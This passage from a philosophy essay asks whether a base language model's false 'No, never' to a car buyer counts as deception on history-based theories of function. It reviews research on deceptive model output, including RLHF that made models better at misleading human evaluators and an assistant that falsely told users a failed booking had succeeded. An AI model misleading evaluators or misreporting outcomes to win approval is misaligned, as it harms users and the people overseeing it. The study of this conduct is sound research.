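Millikan's derived functions offer a way around the problem because they don't require a population of weights. Garson discusses a proposal by Brandon Conley, who thinks that only things that reproduce can have functions of their own. A connection between brain cells doesn't reproduce, so Conley would derive its function from the mechanism that prunes such connections. The same reasoning fits networks quite well. Programmers copy training software from one project to the next because it produces networks that predict accurately. Producing such networks is therefore the software's function, and a network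 it produces in the normal way has the derived function of predicting.

Reproduction alone is not a safe test of function, though. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that clones ball bearings. Because of a quirk in its design, smooth bearings are more likely to fall into certain gaps, and the machine duplicates whatever falls in. Smooth bearings come to outnumber the others, but Schaffner didn't want to say that their smoothness has a function. Pretraining's bias towards accurate prediction, by contrast, is deliberate, because developers wrote the loss into the software for that purpose.

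Developers' intentions are another possible source of functions, one that doesn't depend on selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports an objection from Hurshman, who published *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* in 2024. Hurshman argues that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the components of an opaque network, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. According to its abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* disagrees and derives the components' functions from how people use the whole system, rather than from training. The disagreement makes little difference to the question about pretraining. At that stage developers intend accurate prediction, and nobody in the car-sale example intended a false belief.

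### Prediction as the function

If pretraining confers functions by any of these routes, those functions are to predict text, not to mislead readers. The network's predictions never misled anyone during pretraining, so misleading can't explain why a tendency survived. That makes it an even weaker candidate for a function than the heart's thump, which did occur in earlier hearts.

Selection can also favour a means to an end. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. A model would predict a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics, so training for prediction may select for an ability to track things outside the text. By the same reasoning, a model would predict what dishonest sellers say better if it could recognise when a seller has something to hide. Some part of the network might then have the function of making a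 denial probable when the context contains a repair record and an eager seller.

This possibility is important because it would make the false denial in the car sale more than a slip. The network would be using the record, and using it to arrive at the opposite of what the record shows. Even so, the part in question would have its function because sellers like that do write such denials. Its contribution was to match their words. Fooling a reader contributed nothing to accurate prediction, so training did not select it even as a means. (The sellers' own lies did have the function of misleading, and whether a copy can inherit it is a separate question.)

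Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about what training on text can do. They argue that the internal states of a network that has processed only text can refer to things in the world only if the network has the right causal and historical relations to the world. They think some language models have these relations, particularly those trained further on human feedback. They also see reason for optimism in models' ability to learn new tasks from the text in their prompts. If the relations come mostly from feedback, there is less reason to think that a base model represents cars and accidents at all.

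That would not make the reply meaningless. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it implausible that language models are sources of mental content, but argues that their words can still be meaningful because they depend on an existing language. "No, never" can be a false sentence of English whatever is going on inside the network. The more serious problem for a history-based account is that a false sentence need not have the function of misleading, and nothing in the pretraining objective gives it that function.

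### How readers can affect the training text

Pretraining depends on the corpus as well as the objective, and people decide what goes into the corpus. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give at least three reasons why a model's output might look persuasive or deceptive. The training text may have contained examples of such output, developers may have rewarded it in later training, or the model may have learned that text of that sort usually follows certain instructions. Selection by readers is easiest to see in the rewards, but it can also affect a model through the examples.

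OpenAI trained GPT-2, a base model from 2019, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept a page only if the post linking to it had at least three karma, a score based on other users' votes. OpenAI treated this as a sign that people had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. A hoax could get in because readers found it funny or because they believed it.

Suppose readers vote on which texts enter a training collection, and the candidates include 1,000 false stories told convincingly and 1,000 told clumsily. Readers approve 600 of the convincing ones, because they believe them, and 200 of the clumsy ones. When a network trained on this collection writes a false story, it will tend to write a convincing one three times as often as a clumsy one, whereas without the filter it would have written them equally often. The loss function is the same in both cases, but with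 the filter, the network has a habit of telling false stories convincingly partly because such stories misled readers.

In the limiting case, this undermines the contrast between the two copies of the network. With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy-gradient rule changes nothing after a failure and makes an ordinary prediction update after a success, so it amounts to training for prediction on a corpus of only the lies that worked. Jones and Bergen mention a similar, realistic procedure in which developers train a model on records of people trying to persuade one another, potentially simulating a reward for success. Whether prediction training involves selection for misleading therefore depends on why the text is in the corpus, and can't be determined from the loss function alone.

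In GPT-2's case the connection is probably weak. Users voted on links to whole pages, three karma is a low threshold, and people upvote links for many reasons besides believing them. Attributing a particular false denial about a car to these votes would require showing that the model would have been less likely to write it without them. Researchers could train two networks on similar pages, one with the filter and one without, and compare their false denials. A difference would show that readers' mistakes had influenced the model. Showing that this influence gave the denials a function would require a further argument, because the readers were fooled by other people's pages and never by anything the model wrote.

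Chatbot output also contaminates newer corpora. People have posted a great deal of it on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers who collect web text will pick some of it up. Much of it comes from systems trained on human ratings, and people are more likely to share answers that impressed them. A base model trained on this text imitates post-trained systems even though it has had no post-training itself, so an older model would give the objector a cleaner case.

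### Ratings and reuse

Readers influence the model directly during post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Grindrod describes it, people interact with a model and rate its output, and developers use the ratings to adjust the weights towards output that people rate highly. Usually a second network learns to predict the ratings and supplies the rewards. If raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it convinced them, the training strengthens whatever made it convincing.

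In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its computer programs, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made people more likely to approve of the output but didn't make the output correct more often. Although nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, the rate at which people accepted wrong output rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

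The result is strong evidence that such training can produce misleading output, but weaker evidence that the output has the function of misleading. The rewards during training came from automatic substitutes for human judgement, not from the people who took part in the test. On a strict history-based account, whether the model's new habits have that function depends on whether anyone's false belief helped to shape those substitutes. If raters had been fooled by similar answers and their ratings went into the reward, there is a good case that the habits have the function. If the substitute had a flaw that the model exploited, people were first misled after the selection was over.

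In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, from the same year, Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users played by another language model. In one setting, an assistant learned to tell users that it had made their booking when the booking system had returned an error. As in the car sale, the correct answer was in the text and the reply contradicted it, but here the false reply persisted because it earned approval. Whether it was selected for misleading depends on whether a simulated user can be misled. If misleading requires a false representation in the receiver, the answer depends on whether the simulation had one.

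A model that acquires a function of misleading in this way can keep its function of predicting. Garson allows selection processes to give one trait conflicting functions. For example, an antibody that evolved to attack foreign particles may then be selected, within a single body, for attacking healthy tissue. Similarly, a network might get one function from pretraining and an opposing one from ratings.

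Readers can also select output without anyone changing the model's weights. Suppose the script in the car-sale example recorded which conversations ended in a sale and put those at the top of the document for each new buyer. Base models are good at continuing a pattern, so denials that had worked before would make similar denials more likely. The first "No, never" would still have no function of misleading. It would be like a misleading trait that has only just arisen by mutation, which Artiga and Paternotte don't count as deceptive. After fifty sales, though, the denial would appear largely because earlier buyers had believed it, and there would be good reason to call it deceptive on a history-based account, even if the seller never noticed the change. The same would happen more slowly if people generated dozens of advertisements with a base model and kept reposting whichever one brought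 in buyers.

The script in the original example keeps no such record, and each reply depends only on the car's file and the current correspondence. In that case, the training objective gives no reason to reject claim (2), and the remaining reasons to doubt it come from the corpus. An experiment meant to support the objector should therefore use a base model whose training text predates the spread of chatbots, and the prompt should contain no examples chosen because they succeeded.

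## What base models have been observed to do

The car-sale example assumes that a base model can write the denial a dishonest seller would write, even when the repair record is in its prompt. A list of false statements by real base models won't show whether they do this, because models write false things for different reasons. A model may repeat a common misconception, continue a run of wrong answers in its prompt, or write the lines of a character whom the prompt presents as a liar. It may also, as in the car sale, write a falsehood that the prompt doesn't ask for but that would serve the goal of someone in the prompt.

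Researchers have studied all four, though not equally well. None of the base model experiments described here tested whether the model's text led a real person to believe something false.

### Repeating what people believe

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tested several families of models on it, including the base models GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. They expected training to favour some false answers, because if people repeat a superstition more often than they correct it, a model that predicts text better will repeat it more often too.

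The results for GPT-3 fitted this. The smallest version Lin and colleagues tested, with 350 million parameters (weights), gave true answers to 37.0 per cent of the questions, and the largest, with 175 billion, to 20.4 per cent. A human participant scored 94 per cent. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that mirrors reflect light, while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

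The test was partly biased against the largest model, because Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that it answered correctly. On the 380 questions they hadn't filtered this way, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest, although the second-largest model scored slightly lower than the largest. Larger models did better when they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions wasn't the main problem.

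The decline with size did not hold for all models. An appendix to the same paper covers newer ones, including Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model trained on more heavily filtered text. On a multiple-choice version of the test, truthfulness began to rise again slowly at the largest sizes.

These falsehoods are human-like, but they do little to support the objection. Someone who sincerely warns you that breaking a mirror brings bad luck is mistaken, not lying. A model that learned the warning from such people has, at most, copied their mistake. The Error Condition is supposed to exclude such mistakes from a definition of deception.

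There is also little sign that GPT-3 encoded the right answers while giving the wrong ones. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised its share of true answers from 20.4 to 58.1 per cent, but Lin and colleagues counted answers such as "I have no comment" as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent, so most of the increase came from noncommittal answers.

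### Continuing a run of false answers

A base model can also give a false answer because the answers before it were false. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eight base models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as labelling the sentiment of a text, followed by a new case. The example labels were correct in one version and systematically wrong in the other, so that every positive text might be labelled "negative" and vice versa.

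GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5 per cent accuracy over 14 tasks when given correct examples and 37.4 per cent when given wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that fit the pattern, and after 40 examples it did so twice as often as at the start, so confusion doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues then examined the predictions at each stage of the network's processing. A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a prediction. The logit lens applies the final decoding step to an earlier layer, which shows what the network would have predicted if it had stopped there. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. On most tasks, the two accuracies diverged sharply around layer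 13 or 14. With incorrect examples, switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent.

Part of the cause was a handful of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. Some of these heads picked out the false labels of similar examples and made the same labels more probable. Removing five of them closed, on average, 38.9 per cent of the gap between correct and false examples, while removing five heads chosen at random had almost no effect.

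I think these results are too weak to show that the model had the right answer and then overrode it. An accuracy of 47.7 per cent is still far below what GPT-J achieved with correct examples, so the middle layers were less often wrong but still not reliable. For GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the same operation gained less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping early often helped when the examples were correct, so some of the effect is unrelated to falsehood.

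One of their checks does suggest that the model carries information about the truth. To test whether it had simply learned to use "negative" as a name for positive texts, they replaced the two labels in a sentiment task with "A" and "B", and the middle layers no longer beat chance. With the real words, the middle layers beat chance even though the examples were false, so the ordinary meanings of the labels still affected the computation. Later work using a refined version of the lens found the same pattern in other models. Instruction-tuned versions of three of the base models showed it too, so it isn't limited to base models.

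Still, nobody stood to gain from the wrong labels. A person given a worksheet with all the answers swapped might reasonably keep swapping them, and we wouldn't call that lying. The result is more useful as a warning about how to test the car sale. If the seller's earlier messages contain several false denials, another one may show only that the model continues patterns.

### Speaking for a liar, or for someone with a motive

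If a detective novel breaks off just as the murderer begins to give an alibi, a good base model should continue it with a false one. Nobody who knew they were reading a novel would be deceived. A prompt that tells the model to play a deceiver is similar, because whoever wrote the prompt asked for the lie.

The car sale needs a prompt that gives the model a motive and the facts but doesn't ask it to lie. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. In one of its tasks, one language model plays someone selling a house and another plays the buyer. The seller's prompt lists the house's true features and gives it the goal of persuading the buyer to come to a showing. In an example from the paper, the seller calls a small house "quite spacious".

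To measure how far the buyer ends up from the truth, they write the true features as a list φ of ones and zeros. If b₀ is the buyer's estimated beliefs before the conversation, bₙ the beliefs afterwards and n the number of the seller's messages, the score is

(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n,

where the bars stand for the sum of the differences, feature by feature. In the car sale there is one feature, the accident, and its true value is 1. The buyer's confidence fell from 0.4 to 0.1 after one message, so the distance from the truth grew from 0.6 to 0.9 and the score is 0.3. As with Skyrms's measure, an honest seller's mistake would score the same.

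Abdulhai and colleagues tested the base versions of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, alongside their post-trained versions. They rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so the numbers are better for comparing models than for estimating how often one of them stated a falsehood. These are the results when the prompt did not mention deception:

| Task | 8B base | 8B post-trained | 70B base | 70B post-trained |
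|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for donations | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 0.52 for the larger post-trained model in the house sale, but the 235 per cent increase it reports elsewhere fits 0.67.)

The base models scored higher than their post-trained versions in five of the eight comparisons. This doesn't show that they are better liars, because a base model that loses track of the listed features also leaves the buyer misinformed, and the score can't distinguish this from a lie. Jones and Bergen reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but selectively produce misleading output when instructions or incentives favour it. By that standard, the base models don't look very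 strategic. The larger one had its lowest score in the house sale, where a seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that it may not have engaged fully with the strategic side of the task.

When the prompt for the bargaining task told the models to deceive, the post-trained Llama models also responded more strongly than the base versions did. Post-training seems to make models better at acting on a goal in the prompt, whether or not the goal calls for honesty.

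People took part in this study only as judges, not as buyers. Twenty annotators rated a sample of 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated with the belief score at 0.79, more closely than with any of the four other measures, so the score tracks what onlookers regard as deceptive.

Post-trained models provide more striking evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The share of cases in which the model made an explicitly positive claim rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the truth was negative, and from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when the truth was unknown. The lower figures may not describe a base model, since developers usually train on demonstrations before they use human feedback. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a benchmark for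 customer-service agents that uses source documents to verify that an agent had the relevant knowledge when it lied. Models differed substantially in how readily they deceived under an incentive, which was distinct from how well they could deceive on instruction. The house-sale scores lack this kind of check, but agents that use tools have normally been through post-training, which the objector needs to exclude.

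### Whether the network encodes the truth

There is good evidence that base models have information about which statements are true, at least about simple facts. Without it, their false denials could hardly be more than errors. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 true statements and false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded the network's internal activity for each as a long list of numbers. They then took the difference between the average list for true statements and the average list for false ones. This gives a direction along which true and false statements tend to separate.

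A probe, a simple classifier based on this direction, then sorted statements from a collection it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on the base model was between 77 and 97 per cent, depending on the collection. Probes trained on the base model also worked on the post-trained one, usually with accuracy within a few percentage points of probes trained on the post-trained model itself. So pretraining produces this information and post-training largely preserves it.

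A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain that a representation, in the philosophical sense, is an internal component whose function is to encode information and thereby drive suitable behaviour. Du and colleagues have some evidence of the second part as well. They added the truth direction to the base model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model was judging whether statements were true. This moved its answers by 61 to 83 per cent of the largest possible shift. (If the functions in question come from training, an objector who appeals to such representations can't also hold that pretraining gives networks no functions whatsoever.)

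Du and colleagues studied statements the model was reading, and used examples in the prompt to get it to judge them. In the car sale, by contrast, the model writes the denial itself, and the fact it contradicts comes from a document in the prompt, not from general knowledge.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether the answer it had just written was correct. They used base and post-trained versions of two models. The probes worked best at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the post-trained version of one model, Mistral 7B, a probe at that point ranked a correct trivia answer above a wrong one 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The pattern across layers and words was similar for nearly all the models and tasks.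 In some cases the probes identified the right answer from the internal activity even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

Encoding the right answer while outputting a wrong one resembles lying but isn't sufficient for it. The questions were ordinary ones about trivia, arithmetic and the like, and nothing in them gave the model a reason to mislead. People similarly call a friend by the wrong name while knowing the right one. An objector who found this combination in the car sale would therefore need to show more. Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes failed to carry over between tasks that call on different skills, so a probe that works on capitals may be useless for repair records.

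### What the objector may assume

The objector can safely assume that base models write falsehoods that people would write, and that these vary systematically with the context. The oldest results are the least confounded, because GPT-3 and GPT-J were trained before chatbot transcripts became common. The objector can also reasonably assume that a base model often contains information about whether a simple statement is true.

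It is plausible, but less certain, that a base model will contradict facts in its own prompt when it speaks for someone with a motive to lie. The evidence comes mainly from the house-sale experiment, which used Llama models recent enough to have chatbot text in their training data. None of these studies showed that a base model used the truth to arrive at the falsehood, as a liar does.

A fairly cheap experiment could test this by giving an older base model the car's file, with no earlier lies in the correspondence. The experiment would vary whether the file contains the repair record, and whether the person answering the buyer is the seller or an independent mechanic. Without the record, the probability of a denial might be 0.9 for both. If the record lowers it to 0.1 for the mechanic but only to 0.7 for the seller, then the model has evidently used the record, and what it writes depends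 on who has something to hide. If the probability stays at 0.9 for both, the model has probably ignored the record.

How much the objector needs such a result depends on how the car sale example is used. As a counterexample to a definition meant to cover every possible case, it may only have to be possible, and nothing above suggests that it isn't. But the objector also wanted to answer Millikan's point that nothing in the actual world is like Swampman, and that requires an actual case rather than an invented inbox.

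## Whether a copied lie keeps its function

Swampman resembles Davidson by pure chance, whereas a base model resembles human liars because developers trained it on text containing human lies. Swampman's counterpart would be a network whose weights came together by accident. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay about whether a chatbot's names pick out real people, calls such a network a "swamp-LLM" and denies that its sentences would state truths, even if they matched a real model's word for word.

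On historical theories of function, Swampman has no functions, but a base model plausibly has the function of predicting text, if training can confer functions.

Both differences matter because Millikan gives two reasons why an accidental double has no functions. The double is not a reproduction of anything, and nothing with functions of its own produced it. Neither reason clearly applies to the model's "No, never." Sellers have written those words to buyers many times, and the network that wrote them was produced by software that has a function.

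A defender of the history-based account can use either difference, but the two lead to opposite conclusions about claim (2). If the reply inherits the function of the human lies it copies, it has the function of misleading, and claim (2) is false. If its only function is to predict text, claim (2) is true, and the defender can reject claim (3) by treating the buyer's false belief as a side effect.

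### Direct and derived functions

If a copy exists because earlier items had a certain effect, Millikan calls producing that effect the copy's *direct function*. A new heart's direct function is to pump. A *derived function* comes instead from the item's producer. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) uses the chameleon as an example. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin rearranges pigment to match the surroundings, which hides the animal from predators. On a very unusual background, a chameleon might take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern is not a copy of an earlier one, but it still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism produces patterns for that purpose.

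Human language involves both. Speakers reproduce words and grammatical forms because these have had certain effects on hearers often enough. According to Millikan, the function of the declarative form, the form of ordinary statements, is to give hearers true beliefs. If too many of the statements people heard were false, nobody could learn to understand the language. A speaker's intention can give an utterance a further function, which in a lie conflicts with the function of the public form. The crook's "No, never" therefore has the function of informing the buyer and also of misleading her.

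### The argument from inheritance

People lie because lies work. A child who escapes punishment by denying something will probably try it again, and a seller may copy a false denial that worked for a colleague. The training corpus therefore contains false denials partly because earlier ones misled people. A base model reproduces these denials, so perhaps its own also have the function of misleading people.

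This argument works only if the reply is a copy of earlier lies, and that is not obvious. "No, never" is so short that the corpus surely contains it. But the model could have written "No, never, unless you count a scrape I polished out myself", and perhaps nobody has ever written that. Millikan herself notes that speakers usually reproduce words and forms, not whole sentences. Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, add that "reproduction" can mean copying or simply repeated production. Things of the same type can all come from one mould without any of them being a copy of another. Their example is children, who hear different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars. Similarly, except when it repeats memorised passages, a trained network composes its denials using a general capacity.

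However, the defender doesn't have to find one particular lie that the reply copies, because Millikan's definition allows for several earlier items. The model could be copying a pattern, such as denying damage when there is damage to hide. One sign of copying is that a change in the originals would have changed the copy. If dishonest sellers had always written "Not that I know of", the model would presumably write that instead.

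### Honest denials and fictional lies

Honest sellers also write "No, never", probably far more often than crooks do. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (2016), a research review, reports a survey in which more than a thousand Americans told fewer than two lies a day on average, and five per cent of them told half of the lies. (The title uses "derived" to mean "secondary", not in Millikan's sense.) If the model copies only the words, its false denial seems to inherit their honest function, which it fails to perform.

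But the most common use of something need not determine its function. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex usually goes off uselessly, yet the rare times it keeps something out of the eye explain why we have it. Lies are also more common in some settings than in others. The same review cites a study of online dating in which about 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women misstated at least one physical characteristic, mostly by a little. A network that adds a few centimetres to men's heights in dating profiles, but not in medical records, has learned to do so from people who were lying.

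The issue is therefore which examples taught the network to write "No" when the repair record is in the prompt. Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 sellers' denials of accidents, 950 true and 50 lies. Researchers could train a second network without the 50 lies. If the probability of a denial fell from 0.7 to 0.2 with the record in the prompt, but didn't change without the record, the original network's false denials would depend on the lies. If the probability stayed at 0.7 with or without the record, the lies would have contributed little, and the network might have learned the denial from honest sellers and ignored the record.

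This is a problem for the objector, who needs evidence that the network uses the record to arrive at the falsehood, as a liar would. A network that denies damage in exactly the situations where dishonest sellers do has very probably learned this from dishonest people. So the more closely the reply resembles a lie, the stronger the case that it came from human lies.

The defender also has a difficulty, because a model that learned mainly from fictional liars has copied many lies that never had the function of deceiving a real person. A network can learn to contradict a document most easily from texts that contain both the truth and the lie. Real advertisements seldom contain both, since a crook leaves out the repair record, but crime novels, trial reports and journalists' accounts of frauds do. A murderer's false alibi in a novel never misled a real detective, and the novelist didn't write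 it to mislead readers about anything real. Lies quoted in trial reports suit the defender better, because somebody once told them to real victims.

### Whether the lies' success explains the copy

Even if real lies did teach the model its habit, Millikan's definition also requires that the reply exist *because* those lies misled people. The training program pushes the network towards "No" whether or not anyone believed it, so the objector may seem to win this point easily.

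The machinery that copies DNA doesn't check whether a heart pumps, either, but pumping still affects which DNA gets copied, because animals with weak hearts leave fewer descendants. Likewise, if buyers had never believed false denials, sellers would have stopped writing them and the network would have had fewer to learn from. The model's denials don't need descendants of their own to have a function, just as a mule's heart has the function of pumping even though mules almost never breed.

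So the success of past lies may well be among the causes of the reply, but it is also among the causes of things that plainly don't deceive. Suppose a court stenographer types a swindler's "No, never" into a transcript. The swindler said it because such denials often work, so their success helps to explain why the words are on the page. Yet the transcript's function is to record what the witness said, and the stenographer would have typed a true answer just as faithfully. Unlike the transcript, which stays in a file, the model's reply goes to a buyer, as the original lies did. But it goes to the buyer because of the script, and the person who wrote the script expected true answers.

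Philosophers who write about language models disagree about how a model relates to its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* criticises Steffen Koch's view that models pick up words from the corpus much as people pick them up from one another. According to the essay, internet posts only supply data about sequences of words. Someone who wants to know how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can count it in Kant without caring what Kant meant. If that is right, human lies are also just data, and a model trained on them doesn't inherit their function, just as a table of word frequencies wouldn't.

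The comparison with counting seems hasty, because a table of frequencies doesn't answer buyers. Grindrod's view is more favourable to inheritance. Developers train a model on a long record of people using words for particular purposes. As the model learns when people use a word, it becomes sensitive to whatever made them use it, including the word's function. The function therefore helps explain why the model produces the word. It wouldn't help explain the output of a very simple program that chose each word based only on the one before.

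However, Grindrod's argument is about what makes a model's words meaningful, and it is hard to extend to lies. It relies on functions that benefit both speakers and hearers, which is why both keep to the convention. Hearers keep believing "No, never" because of the times it was true. Misleading was the purpose of individual liars, and Millikan says explicitly that such purposes are not functions of the public forms. If the model inherits the functions of the forms it reproduces, it inherits the function of informing people.

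Some wordings are an exception because they stay in use by misleading people. Fraudsters who write to strangers about a fortune stuck in a foreign bank reuse the letters that bring in money, and other fraudsters copy them. Honest people have no use for these letters, so they stay in circulation because they fool someone. A base model given the opening of such a letter may reproduce the rest quite closely. The argument that the copy inherits the letter's function is good in that case, and claim (2) is probably false. The argument is much weaker for "No, never", which would remain in use even if every seller were honest.

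### An actor, a parrot and a forged banknote

An actor rehearsing the part of Iago tells Othello that he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with Desdemona's handkerchief. A passer-by hears this through an open window and believes it. The line is an exact copy of a lie, and it has misled her, but the actor hasn't deceived her, because he said it to rehearse a play and not for whatever purpose Iago had. A lie's words can therefore lose the function of misleading when someone copies them for another reason. The example doesn't settle cases like the car sale, where the words go to a real buyer and nobody has any purpose for that particular sentence.

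The parrot is a harder case for the defender. Imagine one that lives in a car dealer's office and has learned "No, never" from hearing the dealer lie to customers. A buyer asks about accidents while the dealer is out, and the parrot answers. Every example it learned from was a lie, so its connection to human lies is more direct than the model's. But it repeats whatever it hears often, and it would have learned a true answer the same way. If descent from successful lies were enough for deception, the parrot would deceive the buyer. A defender who finds that absurd needs a further condition, such as the copier being sensitive to the circumstances in which people lie. A network might meet this condition, but the parrot doesn't, since it would also say "No, never" about an undamaged car.

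The example of a forged banknote supports the defender. The forger dies, and a shopkeeper who finds the note in the till gives it to a customer as change. Nobody who now handles the note intends to mislead anyone, but its function is still to pass for real money. So although the seller, the programmer and the developers are innocent, the reply could still have a function of misleading that it acquired earlier from somebody else.

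The shopkeeper, though, hands over the object the forger made. Suppose instead that a museum photographs a drawer of old notes for a catalogue, without noticing that a few are forgeries, and a picture cut from the catalogue ends up in a till. The picture may show a forged note, but the museum would have photographed a genuine one in the same way, so the forger's purpose doesn't seem to have passed to the picture. A model that recites a memorised fraudster's letter resembles the shopkeeper, while one that composes a denial from what it learned from thousands of sellers, most of them honest, is more like the museum.

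### Misleading as a side effect

Even if the reply has not inherited the function of misleading, it may still have a function, whereas nothing about Swampman does. The network that produced the reply plausibly has the function of predicting text, and the reply can derive its own function from that. A new sentence can have a derived function, just as a chameleon's new pattern can. Derived functions are controversial, but Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports that even Garson concedes they might account for new traits that have no selection history of their own.

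Origgi and Sperber point out that one can describe a derived function in general or specific terms. A pattern on a chameleon's skin has the general function of hiding it from predators and the specific function of hiding this chameleon on this leaf. Similarly, the network's output has the general function of matching the text that comes next, and "No" here has the specific function of matching what this seller would write. (In the inbox there is no next word to match, so the network can only supply a likely one.) Neither description includes what the buyer comes to believe.

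On this reading, misleading the buyer is a by-product of accurate prediction, much as misleading drivers is a by-product of the curved passenger-side mirror on a car. Manufacturers curve the mirror to give the driver a wider view, but the curve also makes the cars behind look farther away than they are. The mirror misleads drivers regularly and predictably while working perfectly. We warn people about such mirrors without accusing the mirrors of deception.

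The comparison also shows that the false denial need not be the machine's mistake. A capuchin's mistaken alarm call fails to do what alarm calls are for. The model's reply, however, may be an excellent prediction of what a dishonest seller would write, and so fulfil its function. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* would class a chatbot's false answer as a failure, because it holds that designers built ChatGPT to give true answers, much as they built thermostats to display the right temperature. But the developers of a base model aimed only at accurate prediction. To satisfy the Error Condition, a definition of deception must therefore exclude side effects as well as mistakes.

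The model's false denials resemble a new misleading mutation, which Artiga and Paternotte don't count as deceptive. They compare such a mutation to a collective error because it did not spread by misleading anyone. The model's denials also appeared before they had misled anyone, though they came from training on human text rather than from a chance mutation.

That difference in cause weakens the by-product reading. The mirror would make cars look farther away even if no driver cared about distances. But crooks choose their denials with buyers in mind, so a network that predicts crooks well will produce denials that buyers tend to believe. The reply is convincing because the human lies were, which connects function and side effect much more closely than in the mirror. If a defender explains this connection by saying that the lies' function came along with their wording, they have returned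 to the argument from inheritance. To keep the by-product reading, they have to say that the model copied what made the lies convincing without copying what they were for. This position is coherent, since the picture in the museum's catalogue might also fool a customer without being meant to.

### What is left of the Swampman objection

If a copied lie keeps its function, the model's reply has the function of misleading, and the history-based account counts it as deceptive. For a counterexample, the objector would need a model whose output does not derive from human lies. A swamp-LLM would qualify, but it is as imaginary as Swampman. A more realistic candidate is a network trained on text from which researchers have removed every lie, including fictional ones. Nobody could do this for a corpus of billions of words, but it might be manageable for a small artificial one. If such a network still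 wrote false denials for sellers with something to hide, those denials could not have inherited their function from earlier lies.

If the defense succeeds, though, it has an unwelcome consequence. One network might have learned its false denials from real frauds and another from crime novels. If both sent the same words to the same buyer, the defender would have to accept that only the first deceived her.

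If inheritance fails, as it probably does for "No, never", claim (2) stands and claims (1) and (3) still conflict just as much. But the history-based account's consequence is much less surprising here than in the Swampman case, where historical theories imply that someone who chats with his friends and writes philosophy has no thoughts at all. For the model, the account implies only that a text predictor misled a buyer as a side effect of predicting what a dishonest seller would write. The objector therefore can't rely on the strangeness of the Swampman verdict, and needs separate grounds for claim (3), that the model's reply deceived the buyer rather than merely misled her.

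## What the intuition of deceit responds to

The obvious ground for claim (3) is that the car sale looks like deceit. But someone who calls it deception could mean any of these things:

- The buyer was deceived.
- "No, never" is a lie.
- The model, or the whole system that answers the inbox, deceived the buyer.
- The seller who speaks in the text is lying.
- Somebody is to blame for the buyer's false belief.

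If claim (2) is true, a history-based account has to deny that the model or the system deceived the buyer, but it can accept most of the other judgements. The objector therefore needs an intuition about the model or the system, and it is easy to mistake one of these other judgements for that intuition.

### Being deceived without a deceiver

The philosopher Alfred Mele pointed out that "deceived" can mean "mistaken", as in "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car." To deceive would then be to cause a false belief, and people would do it by accident all the time. Mele deceived his son in this sense when he told him that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, wrongly believing that they were.

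Krstić replies that the conclusion doesn't follow. The son was mistaken and Mele caused the mistake, but this shows that Mele deceived him only if deceiving is the same as causing a false belief, and it isn't. People also end up with false beliefs because they misperceive or miscalculate. So the buyer can be deceived, in the sense of being mistaken about the car, although nothing deceived her.

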